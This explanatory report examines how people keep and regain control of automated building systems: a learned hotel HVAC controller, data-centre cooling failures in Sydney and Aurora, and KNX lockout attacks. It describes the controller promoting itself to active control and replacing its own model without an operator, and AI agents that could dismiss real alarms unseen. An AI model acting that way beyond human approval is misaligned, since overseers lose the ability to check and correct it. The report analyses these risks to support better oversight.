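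A second version of the controller learns each night from the hotel's own records of what the valves did and what followed. Ali and colleagues call these records "the one teacher always correct about causality". This is too generous, because if the old loops never closed a valve in a hot room, the records contain no evidence of what closing it would do. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in their historical data. In a replay of 60 days, an early form of the second version drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent's valve positions. The researchers now penalise it for departing from the controller already in shadow mode. This keeps it steadier but ties it to a controller developed using the abandoned simulator.

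### What the safety envelope limits

The main rule in the controller's safety envelope is a rate limit of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle:

u_t = u_(t−1) + min(10, max(−10, a_t − u_(t−1)))

Here a_t is the position the controller requests, u_t is the position the software allows, and u_(t−1) is the last position anyone commanded. The result must also lie between 0 and 100.

If a valve is 20 per cent open and the controller requests 80 per cent, the software opens it in steps of 10 percentage points, so the move takes at least 30 minutes. Another rule holds positions for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 per cent, which could make the move slower. Each step is calculated from the last command, whatever its source, so the valve does not jump when the learned controller takes over from the BMS.

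The rate limit works well against a single absurd request, which can move the valve by only 10 points before the next cycle starts to correct it, but it does not protect against a controller that is wrong for an hour. On a hot afternoon, a valve that is 60 per cent open could close completely in half an hour and stay closed all evening without breaking the limit. The learned controller would then need half an hour to reopen it to 60 per cent.

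To prevent this, the hotel would need a limit on the valve's position itself. For example, a rule could keep the valve at least 30 per cent open whenever the room is above 26°C. Engineers who know the building would have to choose the right numbers.

### Promotion without an operator

Each unit starts in shadow mode. The software can promote it to active status after at least five hours if it predicts a violation rate below 40 per cent, and an operator can also promote it by hand. If the measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent, the software returns the unit to shadow mode.

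These thresholds look lax, though the definition of a violation may be strict. In a simulation of one unit, comfort violations occurred 57.4 per cent of the time under the historical controls and 42.3 per cent under the learned controller. If the promotion rule counts violations in the same way, the learned controller would have narrowly failed it. An active unit could also be in violation 59 per cent of the time, slightly more often than under the old controls, and remain active.

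Five hours is a short trial. Its 60 cycles could all fall between midnight and five in the morning, when cooling is easiest. The rule also relies on predicted comfort, because the comfort the controller would have produced cannot be measured in shadow mode.

The program that communicates with the BMS sends valve commands only for units that have both active status and a separate "live" status. If the chief engineer grants live status to one unit at a time after studying the log, a person decides each handover. If an installer marks every unit live on the first day, the controller could take over a whole floor of guest rooms overnight under the five-hour rule. A hotel has no reason to hurry, so it could require an engineer's approval after a week of hot weather.

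Status labels can also mislead staff. During development, 78 of the 104 units showed as active while the software was withholding their commands. Tests revealed the mismatch before it reached production.

The second version can also replace its own model. It trains a new one at 2 a.m., and an evaluation program tests it on data from Sundays that were left out of training. If the new model passes, it takes over without a restart. Engineers can restore the old model by copying a file, but they first have to notice that the new one is worse.

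### The hotel scheme and the three tests

Prediction is the hardest of the three tests for this scheme, because the controller turns 21 inputs and a history of the last 20 steps into a valve position. Nobody could work that out by hand, as they can with the duct-pressure rule. The shadow log lets engineers study the controller's advice before it takes over, but the early entries are mixed. The recommended opening generally rose with room temperature, as it should. But the advice swung between extremes for the fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms and were missing from the controller's training. At least 91 of the 104 units must be fan-coil units, because the hotel has only 13 larger ones. Ali and colleagues say their evidence establishes that the controller is fit to take control, but the swings in the log give reason to doubt that for the fan-coil units.

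The separate energy baseline helps detect faults, and other developers could usefully copy it. But it uses daily totals for the whole hotel, so a valve wrongly closed in one guest room would barely change the total, and the small change would count as a saving. Automatic demotion could also miss the fault if it relied on the same room sensor as the controller. Staff would still need an independent thermometer or a complaint from the guest to discover it.

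Takeover is the scheme's strongest point, because the existing BMS still runs every valve. After a handover, engineers should check that switching off the learned controller restores the old control loops. In many building systems, a command stays in force until something releases it, even if the program that sent it has stopped.

### A month in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let two controllers set the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana rather than running them in shadow mode. One used model predictive control, which forecasts how a building will respond over the coming hours, plans the best settings, carries out the first step and plans again. The other, a learned controller, planned ahead with a similar thermal model but fitted it to past data automatically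 and revised it every night.

Each controller ran for about a month, the predictive one in early 2023 and the learned one in early 2025. The researchers compared both with the occupants' usual thermostat settings and adjusted the results for the weather.

| | Usual settings | Model predictive control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
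| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Estimated work to equip another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving came from keeping the house colder. The two controllers' energy savings did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the trial does not show which was more efficient.

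The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold. The other two times, the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had requested for that time of day. In those two cases, the survey revealed discomfort that comparing sensor readings with the setpoint would have missed.

The thermal model's estimate of the sun's heating effect also went wrong, becoming negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. The researchers could spot the error because each number in the model stood for something physical. The hotel controller's neural network has no such numbers to check. Neither controller in the house could set the thermostat below 17°C, a simple limit of a kind that the hotel's rate limit does not provide.

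Failures in outside software and measurements interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took a student between half a day and two days. A lost connection can also corrupt the learning if the controller records a command the thermostat never received and then learns from what followed. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data. They also point out that one day of an engineer's time can cost more than $1,000, or several years of savings in a typical home.

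### How few learned controllers reach real buildings

Most research on these controllers never reaches field testing, as it did in that house. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 2,892 relevant papers, only 4 per cent of them about field tests. Of the 104 field papers they reviewed, just 14 tested reinforcement learning, 11 in commercial buildings and three in homes.

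Other reviews give higher figures. Khabbazi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that about 11 per cent of 77 reinforcement learning studies took place in real buildings. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings* gives 23 per cent for studies since 2019. The reviews cover different sets of papers, and all of them count publications, so they would miss a controller that a company installed in many buildings without publishing anything about it.

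*Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI products for buildings are on the market, but that their reliability is unclear because long-term studies are lacking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) call commercial controllers of their type "virtually non-existent". Most of these researchers work for Georg Fischer, which is developing one. Their controller heated an occupied home from 24 March to 5 April 2026 and kept it within its comfort limits, but the test was an easy one because it lasted only 13 days and took place in spring.

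Existing field tests often overstate savings. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71 per cent used methods that may give unreliable estimates. Average cost savings in the more reliable tests were 13 per cent in commercial buildings and 16 per cent in homes, which would still interest most owners. Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed what the controllers cost to install and maintain, so the net benefit is uncertain.

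A common mistake is to test a controller in a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a building in winter where a new controller let a quarter of the floor area run cooler. Heating that part cost $1.83 less over five days, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But heat flowed into it from the neighbouring space, which cost $1.21 more to heat. The whole building therefore saved $0.62, or about 1.5 per cent.

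Starting with a few rooms limits the harm from a bad controller, but it also makes the measured savings misleading. A hotel could use the first few rooms to check comfort and practise switching back, then measure energy only once the whole building has changed over.

### Agents for facility staff

Vendors have begun to offer software that does more than set valves. In October 2026, Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, which combines AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out tasks) with simulated copies of a building that update with its live data. Honeywell claims that the agents can sort and verify alarms, spot failing equipment and coordinate actions across a building's systems.

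According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), customers can run Honeywell's product in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. These are also vendor claims, and the article gives no measured results. Honeywell is piloting the product at six sites, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore.

Filtering out false alarms could help overstretched staff a great deal, but if an agent dismisses a real alarm, the operator may never learn that there was anything to override. A buyer could ask for an engineer to check a random sample of dismissed alarms each week. The buyer should also find out which actions wait for approval in semi-autonomous mode, and what the software does if nobody answers.

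Ali and colleagues set a stricter limit for their own system. They plan to add an agent built on a language model that will review the logs, report problems and help set up equipment, but never issue a valve command. They cite a 2026 review by Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, which covered 66 studies and found that using language models to control heating and cooling on their own was still at the research stage.

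## Two data-centre cooling failures: Sydney in 2023 and Aurora in 2025

In August 2023, lightning near Sydney stopped the chillers at a group of Microsoft data centres, and staff could not restart all of them in time. In November 2025, workers in Aurora, Illinois, made a mistake while preparing a cooling plant for winter, and one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges stopped trading for more than ten hours. Nobody has publicly attributed either failure to AI, but both show what can happen when people have to take over a cooling plant in trouble, as they would if a learned controller failed badly.

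### How Sydney lost two halls

At 18:41 local time on 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from the site, and the grid voltage sagged. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that quotes Microsoft's final review at length, reports that the sag shut down chillers at several data centres. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not.

Five of those 13 served two adjacent halls of servers for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. A chiller needs water flowing through it, so its controls signal a pump to start, but these pumps never got the signal. The halls' two standby chillers started automatically, but one tripped offline again within minutes, leaving one chiller running for two halls that needed at least four.

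Microsoft had a written emergency procedure for this. Technicians went up to the roofs and restarted the chillers by hand, one data centre at a time. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the pipes was so hot that a protective mechanism kept those chillers from starting, to prevent damage. The servers were still heating the water, so the only remedy left was to switch them off.

The main events, timed in minutes after the voltage sag, come from Microsoft's reviews. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reproduces part of the timeline, and The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023) adds the arrival times.

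| Minutes after the sag | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 60 | Technicians reach the roof to inspect the chillers |
| 109 | Monitors report failures in storage and databases |
| 154 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 159 | The chiller manufacturer's staff arrive |
| 173 | Microsoft decides to shut down the equipment in both halls |
| 211 | The chillers are running again |
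| 289 | The halls are back at a safe temperature |
| 389 | All the equipment has power again |

Once the servers were off, the water cooled enough for the chillers to restart within 38 minutes. Most services recovered about 14 hours after the sag, but the last ones took until 3 September.

Recovery was slow partly because people had to take over other automated work too. Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware, and the diagnostic tools could not find the data they needed because the storage servers were down. Technicians therefore removed components and put them back one at a time to find the faulty ones. Microsoft's recovery software slowed recovery further by marking some healthy machines as unhealthy.

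The database engineers had an even larger job. One group of servers holding more than 250,000 databases was failing, and Microsoft had no well-tested tool for moving databases out of a failing group, so engineers had to script each move. At one minute of an engineer's time per database, ten engineers working without a break would have needed about 17 days. Many of the databases were still working, but Microsoft had trouble identifying them, so it could not tell customers whether they were affected.

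Those customers included Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar. Another was Global-Roam, a software company that used Azure. According to its log, *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), its systems began to fail about two hours after the sag. The company told its clients that it had few options and was waiting for Microsoft.

### Why Microsoft's two reviews gave different numbers

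Global-Roam's log dates Microsoft's preliminary review to 2 September and its final one to 21 September. Articles based on the first describe five failed chillers, while later ones describe 13. Both numbers are right. The preliminary review covered the seven chillers that served the two halls, five of which had been running and two on standby. The final review covered every chiller that needed a manual restart across several data centres. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's Asia-Pacific data-centre operations, put the total affected at 20. According to SQLServerCentral's *A Staffing Disaster*, the technicians reached eight of the 13 before the water at the other five became too hot.

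Microsoft first said it had three staff on site that night, too few to restart the chillers promptly. It later explained that this figure included only the technicians who could reset chillers. Other employees were also on site, and more were in an operations centre.

Microsoft also changed its view of whether three technicians were enough. In the final review, it said they could have prevented the outage by restarting the chillers in order of load, beginning with those that served the hottest halls. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went* had concluded from the preliminary review that extra staff would only have reached the same result faster, because the chillers themselves had problems. The final review makes this unlikely. The fault prevented an automatic restart, but hot water prevented a manual one, and a technician who arrived earlier could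 have restarted the chillers before the water became too hot.

### How long a takeover takes

A short calculation can test Microsoft's claim. If N chillers need a restart, each restart takes m minutes, and k teams work at the same time, the work takes

t = N × m / k

minutes. The plant is safe if the technicians finish before the equipment overheats.

Most of the numbers come from Microsoft's accounts. N was 13, and k was 1 because a single team went from one data centre to the next. The first service failures came at minute 109, which can be used as an estimate of when the equipment overheated.

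The time per restart has to be assumed, but the timeline suggests an upper limit. If the team began restarting chillers when it reached the roof at minute 60 and had dealt with eight by minute 154 at the latest, each took no more than about 12 minutes on average. Ten minutes, including the walk between chillers, is a reasonable guess.

With these figures, 13 restarts take 13 × 10 / 1 = 130 minutes, so the team would have been too late even if it had already been on the roof when the lightning struck. It took the team an hour to get there, so the last chiller would have started at minute 190.

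However, the two halls needed only four of the site's chillers and already had one, so three more would have been enough. Those three came after eight others in the order the team followed, making 11 restarts, but would have come first if the team had gone in order of load. The table adds the 60-minute delay to each case and rounds up where the chillers do not divide evenly between teams. It also assumes that technicians work in pairs, so a shift of seven could form three teams.

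| Restart order | Teams | Restarts needed | Four chillers running at | Compared with minute 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre after another | 1 | 11 | Minute 170 | 61 minutes late |
| One data centre after another | 2 | 11 | Minute 120 | 11 minutes late |
| One data centre after another | 3 | 11 | Minute 100 | 9 minutes early |
| Highest load first | 1 | 3 | Minute 90 | 19 minutes early |

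Both of Microsoft's statements about staffing are therefore sound. Three technicians were too few for their procedure, but probably enough for a better one. Changing the order would have saved more time than adding four people, and would have required no extra night staff.

The margins are thin. At 12 minutes per restart, three teams using the old order would have finished with one minute left, and a single team using the new order would have had 13 minutes left. The deadline may also have come before minute 109, because a manual restart is impossible once the water is too hot, whatever the state of the servers. If the water got too hot at minute 95, only the new order would have worked, and at minute 85 neither would have. Getting to the roof sooner would have helped in every case, since the first hour took more than half the available time.

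Load matters because it sets the deadline. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep water moving past the servers, the time until the water is too hot is roughly

t = M × c × ΔT / P

where M is the mass of water in the pipes, c its specific heat, ΔT the temperature rise that the chillers can tolerate, and P the heat from the servers. As an invented example, 100 tonnes of water that can warm by 15°C will absorb 1,000 kilowatts for about 105 minutes. With 2,000 kilowatts, it lasts about 52 minutes. The air and the building itself absorb some heat too, so real halls have a little longer. A team that goes round in geographical order may spend its first hour on a half-empty hall that could have waited until midnight.

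Any building owner can do this calculation before an emergency. The person who writes the procedure needs to time a few restarts, find out how many people work the smallest shift, and ask what temperature locks the chillers out. If the work takes 170 minutes and only 109 are available, staff cannot complete the manual fallback in time.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft rewrote the emergency procedure so that technicians restart the chillers with the highest load first. It raised the night team from three technicians to seven as a stopgap while it updated the software that manages the chillers. With the update, the chillers should restart automatically after a sag. Hughes considered the update the proper remedy and said you "never want to deploy humans to fix problems" that software can handle.

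Outside experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. John Booth, a data-centre consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that three people is a normal night shift and that he suspected a basic design flaw, because backup generators should have kept the cooling running. Generators may not have helped, since they take several seconds to start and most voltage sags end before then. But Booth also wanted operators to test how the whole site responds when the chillers fail, and such a test might well have shown that the pumps would not start.

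Ron Davis of Uptime Institute had dealt with a similar incident, in which spare equipment failed to start and the water quickly became too hot for any chiller to restart. He said there is no reliable rule of thumb for staffing, and he could not judge whether three or seven technicians were enough without a formal calculation. He thought practising the procedure might have shown Microsoft that it needed more people.

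### Aurora's cold-weather mistake

The staff in Aurora had much more warning than those in Sydney. CyrusOne, which owns and runs data centres, bought the building in 2016 from CME Group, which runs the exchange, and leased it back to CME for 15 years. CME's customers traded an average of more than 26 million contracts a day in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The plant used cooling towers, which release heat outdoors by evaporating some of their water. The water can freeze in cold weather, so operators drain towers or run them differently in winter. On 26 November, the day before Thanksgiving, on-site staff and contractors switched the Aurora towers to their cold-weather mode.

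In Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), a CyrusOne spokesperson explains that the workers did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system. Bloomberg's reporters later saw a confidential report on the causes. Their article, which Carrier Management republished, also says that the switch did not follow protocol and that rising temperatures then overwhelmed the plant. A likely mechanism is that the towers could not release enough heat, so the water returning to the chillers was too warm and made them work harder.

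CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) puts the start of the technical problems about 12 hours before the cooling outage that halted the markets. Microsoft's technicians in Sydney had less than a sixth of that time.

CME said the first repairs led to the failure of several chillers, and the confidential report also describes the early work as harmful. CyrusOne eventually restarted some chillers at limited capacity, brought in temporary cooling equipment, and sent senior engineers and its chief executive to the site. The building never lost power, but computers cannot run for long without cooling, and trading in gold, oil, interest rates and many other products stopped from Tokyo to London.

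The takeover calculation would not have predicted this outage, because it assumes that people know what to do and only need time to do it. The staff at Aurora had time but apparently misunderstood the fault or how to fix it. A wrong repair can also increase N before the work is finished, if a team that began with towers to fix ends up with several failed chillers as well.

Both plants had spare machines. iTnews describes the Sydney halls as having "N+2" cooling, meaning two more chillers than the plant normally runs, and de Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, applies the same term to Aurora. Spares work best when machines fail independently. Suppose a plant has six chillers, needs four, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action on a given day. The chance that exactly three are out together is

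20 × 0.01³ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.00002

or about one in 50,000, and the chance of losing more than three is far smaller. But if one winter changeover in 1,000 goes wrong in a way that disables the whole plant, then on the day of the changeover that mistake is 50 times more likely to stop the cooling than a chance run of breakdowns. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) lists other causes that redundant chillers can share, including controls, pipes and power feeds. In Sydney it was the power supply.

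After the outage, CyrusOne revised its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and expanded staff training. It also installed additional redundancy in the cooling systems, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). Of these changes, the extra cooling is the easiest for a tenant to see, but it does the least to prevent another botched changeover, unless the new equipment is separate enough to keep running through one.

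### Who ran the building

CyrusOne had outsourced the running of about 50 North American data centres to the property services company Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL). People familiar with the decision told Bloomberg that it had divided CyrusOne's executives. Supporters expected JLL to standardise operations across sites, while opponents feared that service would get worse. Some prospective tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of the landlord's own staff on site in an emergency. CyrusOne still oversees operations. Other data-centre companies have similar arrangements, although CyrusOne's rival QTS does not outsource this work.

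The published evidence doesn't settle whether outsourcing caused the Aurora outage. Most of what Bloomberg reported about the arrangement comes from unnamed people, and nobody has compared outage rates at outsourced and in-house sites of similar age. CyrusOne blamed both "onsite staff and contractors". Microsoft had its own technicians in Sydney, and the cooling failed there too.

Still, the worry is reasonable. A standard playbook for 50 sites helps with routine maintenance and training new people, but the Aurora plant was about 20 years old and came from a different owner, so it probably had quirks that a general procedure would miss. The people who knew those quirks may have left when the contract changed hands, a problem that consultants also described in ordinary office buildings.

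Outside specialists can also arrive too late. Booth said data centres often rely on outside firms for emergency work, with a response time of four hours. Sydney's servers began to fail in less than two hours. The chiller manufacturer's staff came faster than such a contract requires, but still arrived 50 minutes after the first failures. A four-hour response is adequate for replacing a broken pump while the spare is running, but if all the chillers stop together, only people already in the building can help in time.

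A landlord that hires another company to do the work still loses money when the work goes badly. After the outage, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup noted that data-centre leases may let tenants leave over cooling failures. CyrusOne therefore had strong reasons to supervise the winter changeover closely, and could have required a second engineer to check each step before the towers changed mode.

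### CME's decision to wait

CME had its own backup data centre in the New York area. It decided not to move there because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage. Bloomberg described the recovery plan as complex, and CME could not make the switch without interrupting trading.

The decision was defensible at the time. If engineers expect the cooling back in an hour and a move takes several, it makes sense to wait. But the same reasoning can apply every hour for as long as the repair seems close. CME had also sold the building nine years earlier, so it was probably relying on what others told it about the repair.

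Setting a time limit in advance avoids this problem. If a move takes three hours, CME could decide beforehand to wait three hours and then move, whatever the latest repair estimate. If the cooling came back after two hours, CME would have avoided a needless move. If the repair took ten hours, trading would resume after six. With this rule, the halt never lasts more than twice as long as it would have with perfect foresight. The three-hour figure is an assumption, and moving has its own risks, so an exchange might sensibly choose a longer limit, but it should choose that limit before a failure occurs.

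CME's customers had even fewer backup options. Thomas Texier, head of clearing at the London brokerage Marex, told Fortune that there are few other places to trade the main futures products.

### How often staff fail to follow procedures

Failure to follow established procedures, as happened at Aurora, is still the leading cause of outages that involve human error, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026). Unclear or inconsistent procedures are also common in these outages. Power problems remain the leading cause of serious outages overall.

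Uptime Institute found that the outage rate per site had fallen for the fifth year in a row, though more slowly than before. About one operator in ten said its most recent outage had serious or severe effects. In the company's 2025 survey, 57 per cent of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it cost more than $1 million. These figures rely partly on operators' own reports and partly on news coverage, which is more likely to include an outage at an exchange than one at a small hosting firm.

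Data Center Dynamics' *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which is based on a register of energy incidents, is less reassuring. Both findings can be true, because a power failure need not cause an outage if the batteries and generators work, and a total can rise because there are more sites or because people report more incidents. Neither source measures how often staff had to take over a plant and how often they succeeded, which is what a site manager most needs to know.

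"Failure to follow procedures" also covers very different faults, such as skipping a step to save time and being unable to find the current version of the procedure. The Sydney technicians followed their procedure, but it led them to the wrong chillers first. A manager who responds to every outage by telling staff to be more careful will miss errors in the procedure itself.

### The case for more automation

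Industry executives told Bloomberg that the Aurora site used outdated cooling technology and lacked both basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human lapses. In their view, people there had too much to do by hand, which would make the problem too little automation rather than over-dependence on it.

The case for automating these checks is strong, because a seasonal changeover is a known sequence of steps that a few written rules could check. For example, the controls could block a change of mode until sensors confirm that the right valves are open, then return the towers to their previous mode if the water leaving them gets too warm. These rules need no learned controller, and any competent engineer could predict what they would do. They would also work overnight and on public holidays.

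The Sydney failure supports the same conclusion. If the chillers had restarted automatically, staff would not have had to run across a roof, and no realistic number of extra staff could have restarted them as quickly as a working signal. Backup rules like Google's, which take over when a learned controller is switched off, would not have helped either plant much, because such rules are of little use when the chillers will not start.

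But the executives' argument is hard to check. Bloomberg did not name the executives, and outside engineers cannot read the confidential report to judge whether better controls would have prevented this mistake. Controls that override people can also cause trouble, as the mechanism that locked out Sydney's last five chillers did. It probably protected expensive machines from damage, and a wrecked chiller would have delayed recovery much longer, but it also took away the technicians' last chance to cool the halls without shutting down the servers. Operators need to know about such limits before they plan a manual takeover.

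Uptime Institute reports that operators are investing in automation and controls to manage complexity, and warns that this can bring different kinds of problems. Several occurred in Sydney in one night, including the missing pump signal and the recovery software that marked healthy machines as unhealthy. Automating the restart was still the right decision, because technicians could easily fail to complete a manual restart in time.

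However, it makes Bainbridge's problem worse. If the new software works, Microsoft's technicians will rarely restart a chiller by hand. The extra night staff were there only until the software was ready, so the next time the automatic restart fails, a smaller and less practised team may have to restart the chillers manually. Restarting those with the highest load first would then matter even more than it did in 2023.

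## Buildings whose owners were locked out of their own controls

In October 2021, a German engineering firm lost control of an office building that it had equipped with automatic lighting, heating and shutters. Attackers had erased the programs from most of the devices and locked them with a password only they knew. Unlike the technicians in Sydney, who ran out of time, and those in Aurora, who apparently made the wrong repair, the German firm had weeks and knew what every device should do, but it could not get into them.

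### Several weeks at the circuit breakers

Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) draws on interviews with Limes Security, the Austrian company that the firm called for help. About three-quarters of the building's several hundred devices had stopped working, and people had to switch the central circuit breakers by hand to get light. In *House of Br1cks*, his slides on the case for Limes Security, Eberstaller adds that the building had lost its heating, ventilation and shutters. A dentist practising there had to stop work because the compressed air supply for the drill had failed.

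The firm still had its programming files but could not restore the devices in the usual way because they did not accept new programs. Every manufacturer it contacted considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

The researchers told Dark Reading that guessing the password would take over a year, and Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022) gives their estimate as four years. They eventually recovered it from a device that protected its memory less well than the others. The attackers had used the same password on every device, so the firm typed it into its software and had the building running again within 30 minutes. The recovery depended on luck, because the owner would probably have had to buy new devices if all of them had protected their memory properly or if each had had its own password.

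The attackers demanded no ransom, and the devices kept no logs, so nobody knows who they were or what they wanted. By November 2022, the researchers had counted at least 20 affected buildings and thought the attacks had slowed.

### How an unused password kept the owner out

The building used KNX, a standard that lets controls from different manufacturers work together and is common in Europe. A KNX system has no central computer. Each device holds its own small program, and the devices usually exchange messages over a shared cable. Pressing a wall button sends a message, and a relay elsewhere in the building switches the light. Installers write the programs with an engineering tool called ETS and save them in a project file.

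Many of these devices accept a password called the BCU key (for "bus coupling unit"). The KNX Association, the body behind the standard, says on its support page *BCU Keys* that nobody can reprogram a locked device without the key, and that some installers set one to stop other people from changing their work. But the key is optional, and if the installer leaves it blank, anyone who can reach the device can set one and control the device from then on.

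CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency, describes the weakness. It affects devices that have no key, and people often cannot reset a key without entering the current one. This restriction is sensible, because an easy reset would also let an intruder remove the protection. An older KNX Association support page advised users who had lost a key to return the devices to the manufacturer, and added that "of course, the manufacturers know how to do this", but the manufacturers that the German firm asked did not know how. A few months later, ABB's *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack* (2022) told ABB customers to replace any device whose key they had lost. The KNX Association now says that a factory reset sometimes helps, but that not all devices support one.

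The programs were simple rules such as "if somebody walks down the corridor, turn on the light", so anyone could have predicted what the system would do, and everyone noticed when it stopped. Of the three tests, the building failed only takeover, but it failed that test completely because its owner depended on access that neither the owner nor the firm had secured.

### The weakness in 2026

On 15 July 2026, CISA (2026) added the KNX weakness to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using, "based on evidence of active exploitation". OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4346* lists 29 July as the deadline for American federal agencies to deal with it. The listing does not necessarily mean that a new wave of attacks had begun, because CISA's earlier advisory also mentions reports of active exploitation. CISA does not say how many buildings were affected.

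No software patch exists, because the weakness is in the standard itself. *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (inside.lighting, 2026) cites Limes Security as saying that scans by Alpha Strike Labs still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems exposed to the internet. Some of these systems may be protected by keys on all their devices.

Keuper (2019) counted a similar number, 17,444 exposed buildings, in *Vulnerability in KNX Standard for Residential and Commercial Building Automation*. But his scan found almost as many in Spain as in Germany, while the recent scans found them concentrated in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so they probably did not count the same things. The difference of about 1,400 is therefore not evidence that owners have been disconnecting their buildings. The number of exposed systems was in the thousands in 2019 and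 still is.

### Lockouts without an attacker

An owner can also be locked out through ordinary carelessness. In *BAU Password reset*, a post on the KNX Association's support forum, someone who maintains a lighting system asks how to reprogram its sensors and relays. The software requires a password that the original contractor never handed over, and nobody can reach the contractor.

This kind of lockout is easy to miss because the devices keep running their old programs. The lights work, so nobody has a reason to ask about passwords until a tenant moves a wall and wants the switches changed. The software also hides the problem. *Security*, an article on the KNX Association's website, recommends always setting a key and assures installers that ETS never asks for it if they use the original project file. An installer could therefore look after a building for ten years without typing the key,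 and discover only when the laptop with the project file breaks that nobody wrote it down.

An owner needs both the key that unlocks the devices and the file that records how they were set up. The German firm had the file but no key, and was stuck for weeks. Without the file, it could have used the key to get into several hundred empty devices, but somebody would have had to work out what each one used to do. A factory reset has a similar result. The reset Siemens describes for a KNX device restores its original settings, and an engineer then has to set the device up again with ETS.

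Rebuilding a lost file is slow. An installer writing in the trade magazine KNXtoday starts with a spreadsheet of every button and sensor and what it controls, then writes the programs again. The customer pays for this work, but the building only does what it did before, so some customers refuse, and the installer has to keep patching a system that nobody has fully documented. Another installer, in the forum thread *Takeover exicisting system => upload*, worried about having to tell a client that half the building had stopped working after one change to the settings.

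A contributor to *Feature Request.. Project viewer with changelog* complains that the files customers receive are often incomplete, out of date or themselves password-protected. Most customers do not have the software to open the files, so they cannot check them and have to trust the installer.

### What people can run by hand

The circuit breakers worked as a fallback for the lights because a light only needs to be on or off. Heating is harder to control by hand because somebody has to measure the temperature, adjust the valve and come back later to measure again.

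The takeover calculation from the Sydney case gives very different results for lighting and heating. Suppose an office has 40 lighting circuits and a caretaker needs half a minute to switch each one. Switching them all takes 20 minutes, twice a day. If the same office has 60 heating valves that each need a two-minute adjustment every hour, the work takes 120 minutes per hour, enough to occupy two people full-time.

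| Function | Can people run it by hand? | What the building needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | Yes, easily | Switches wired into the circuit, or relays with a mechanical lever |
| Shutters | Yes, one at a time | A local up-and-down switch or a crank |
| Compressed air | Yes, if the compressor regulates its own pressure | A local starter |
| Ventilation | Roughly, at a fixed speed | A fan switch that bypasses the controls, with frost and fire protection wired separately |
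| Heating | Poorly, and only with constant attention | A thermostat that works alone, or valves that open by hand |

Owners can overestimate how much of this they have, because a KNX wall button looks like an ordinary switch. They can check by turning off the power supply to the KNX cable on a quiet Saturday, with an engineer present, and walking round the building to see what still works. Such a test might also have revealed that the dentist's compressed air depended on the controls, a connection that is easy to leave off a list.

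Few owners would want to give up automation to avoid this risk, because a building with a mechanical switch for every lamp would waste a lot of electricity in empty rooms. Installing a few local controls for whatever tenants cannot do without costs much less than giving up automation.

### What an owner should hold

The table compares the German attack with the case of the contractor whom nobody could reach.

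| What the owner holds | In the German attack | With an unreachable contractor |
|---|---|---|
| A key, set and written down | Would probably have stopped the attackers from setting their own | Lets a new firm reprogram the devices |
| Current project files | The firm had them; they did not prevent the lockout but made the final recovery quick | Save the new firm from rewriting everything |
| Drawings and a list of network connections | Might have revealed the exposed connection, if somebody had checked | Show what each device controls |
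| Local manual controls | Would not have prevented the lockout, but more tenants could have kept working | Matter only if a device fails |
| A contract duty to hand all this over | No protection by itself | Gets the key to the owner while the contractor is still around |

A written record of the keys would have been useless in the German building if nobody had set any. The installer should therefore set and test a key on every device that accepts one before giving the owner a copy of the keys.

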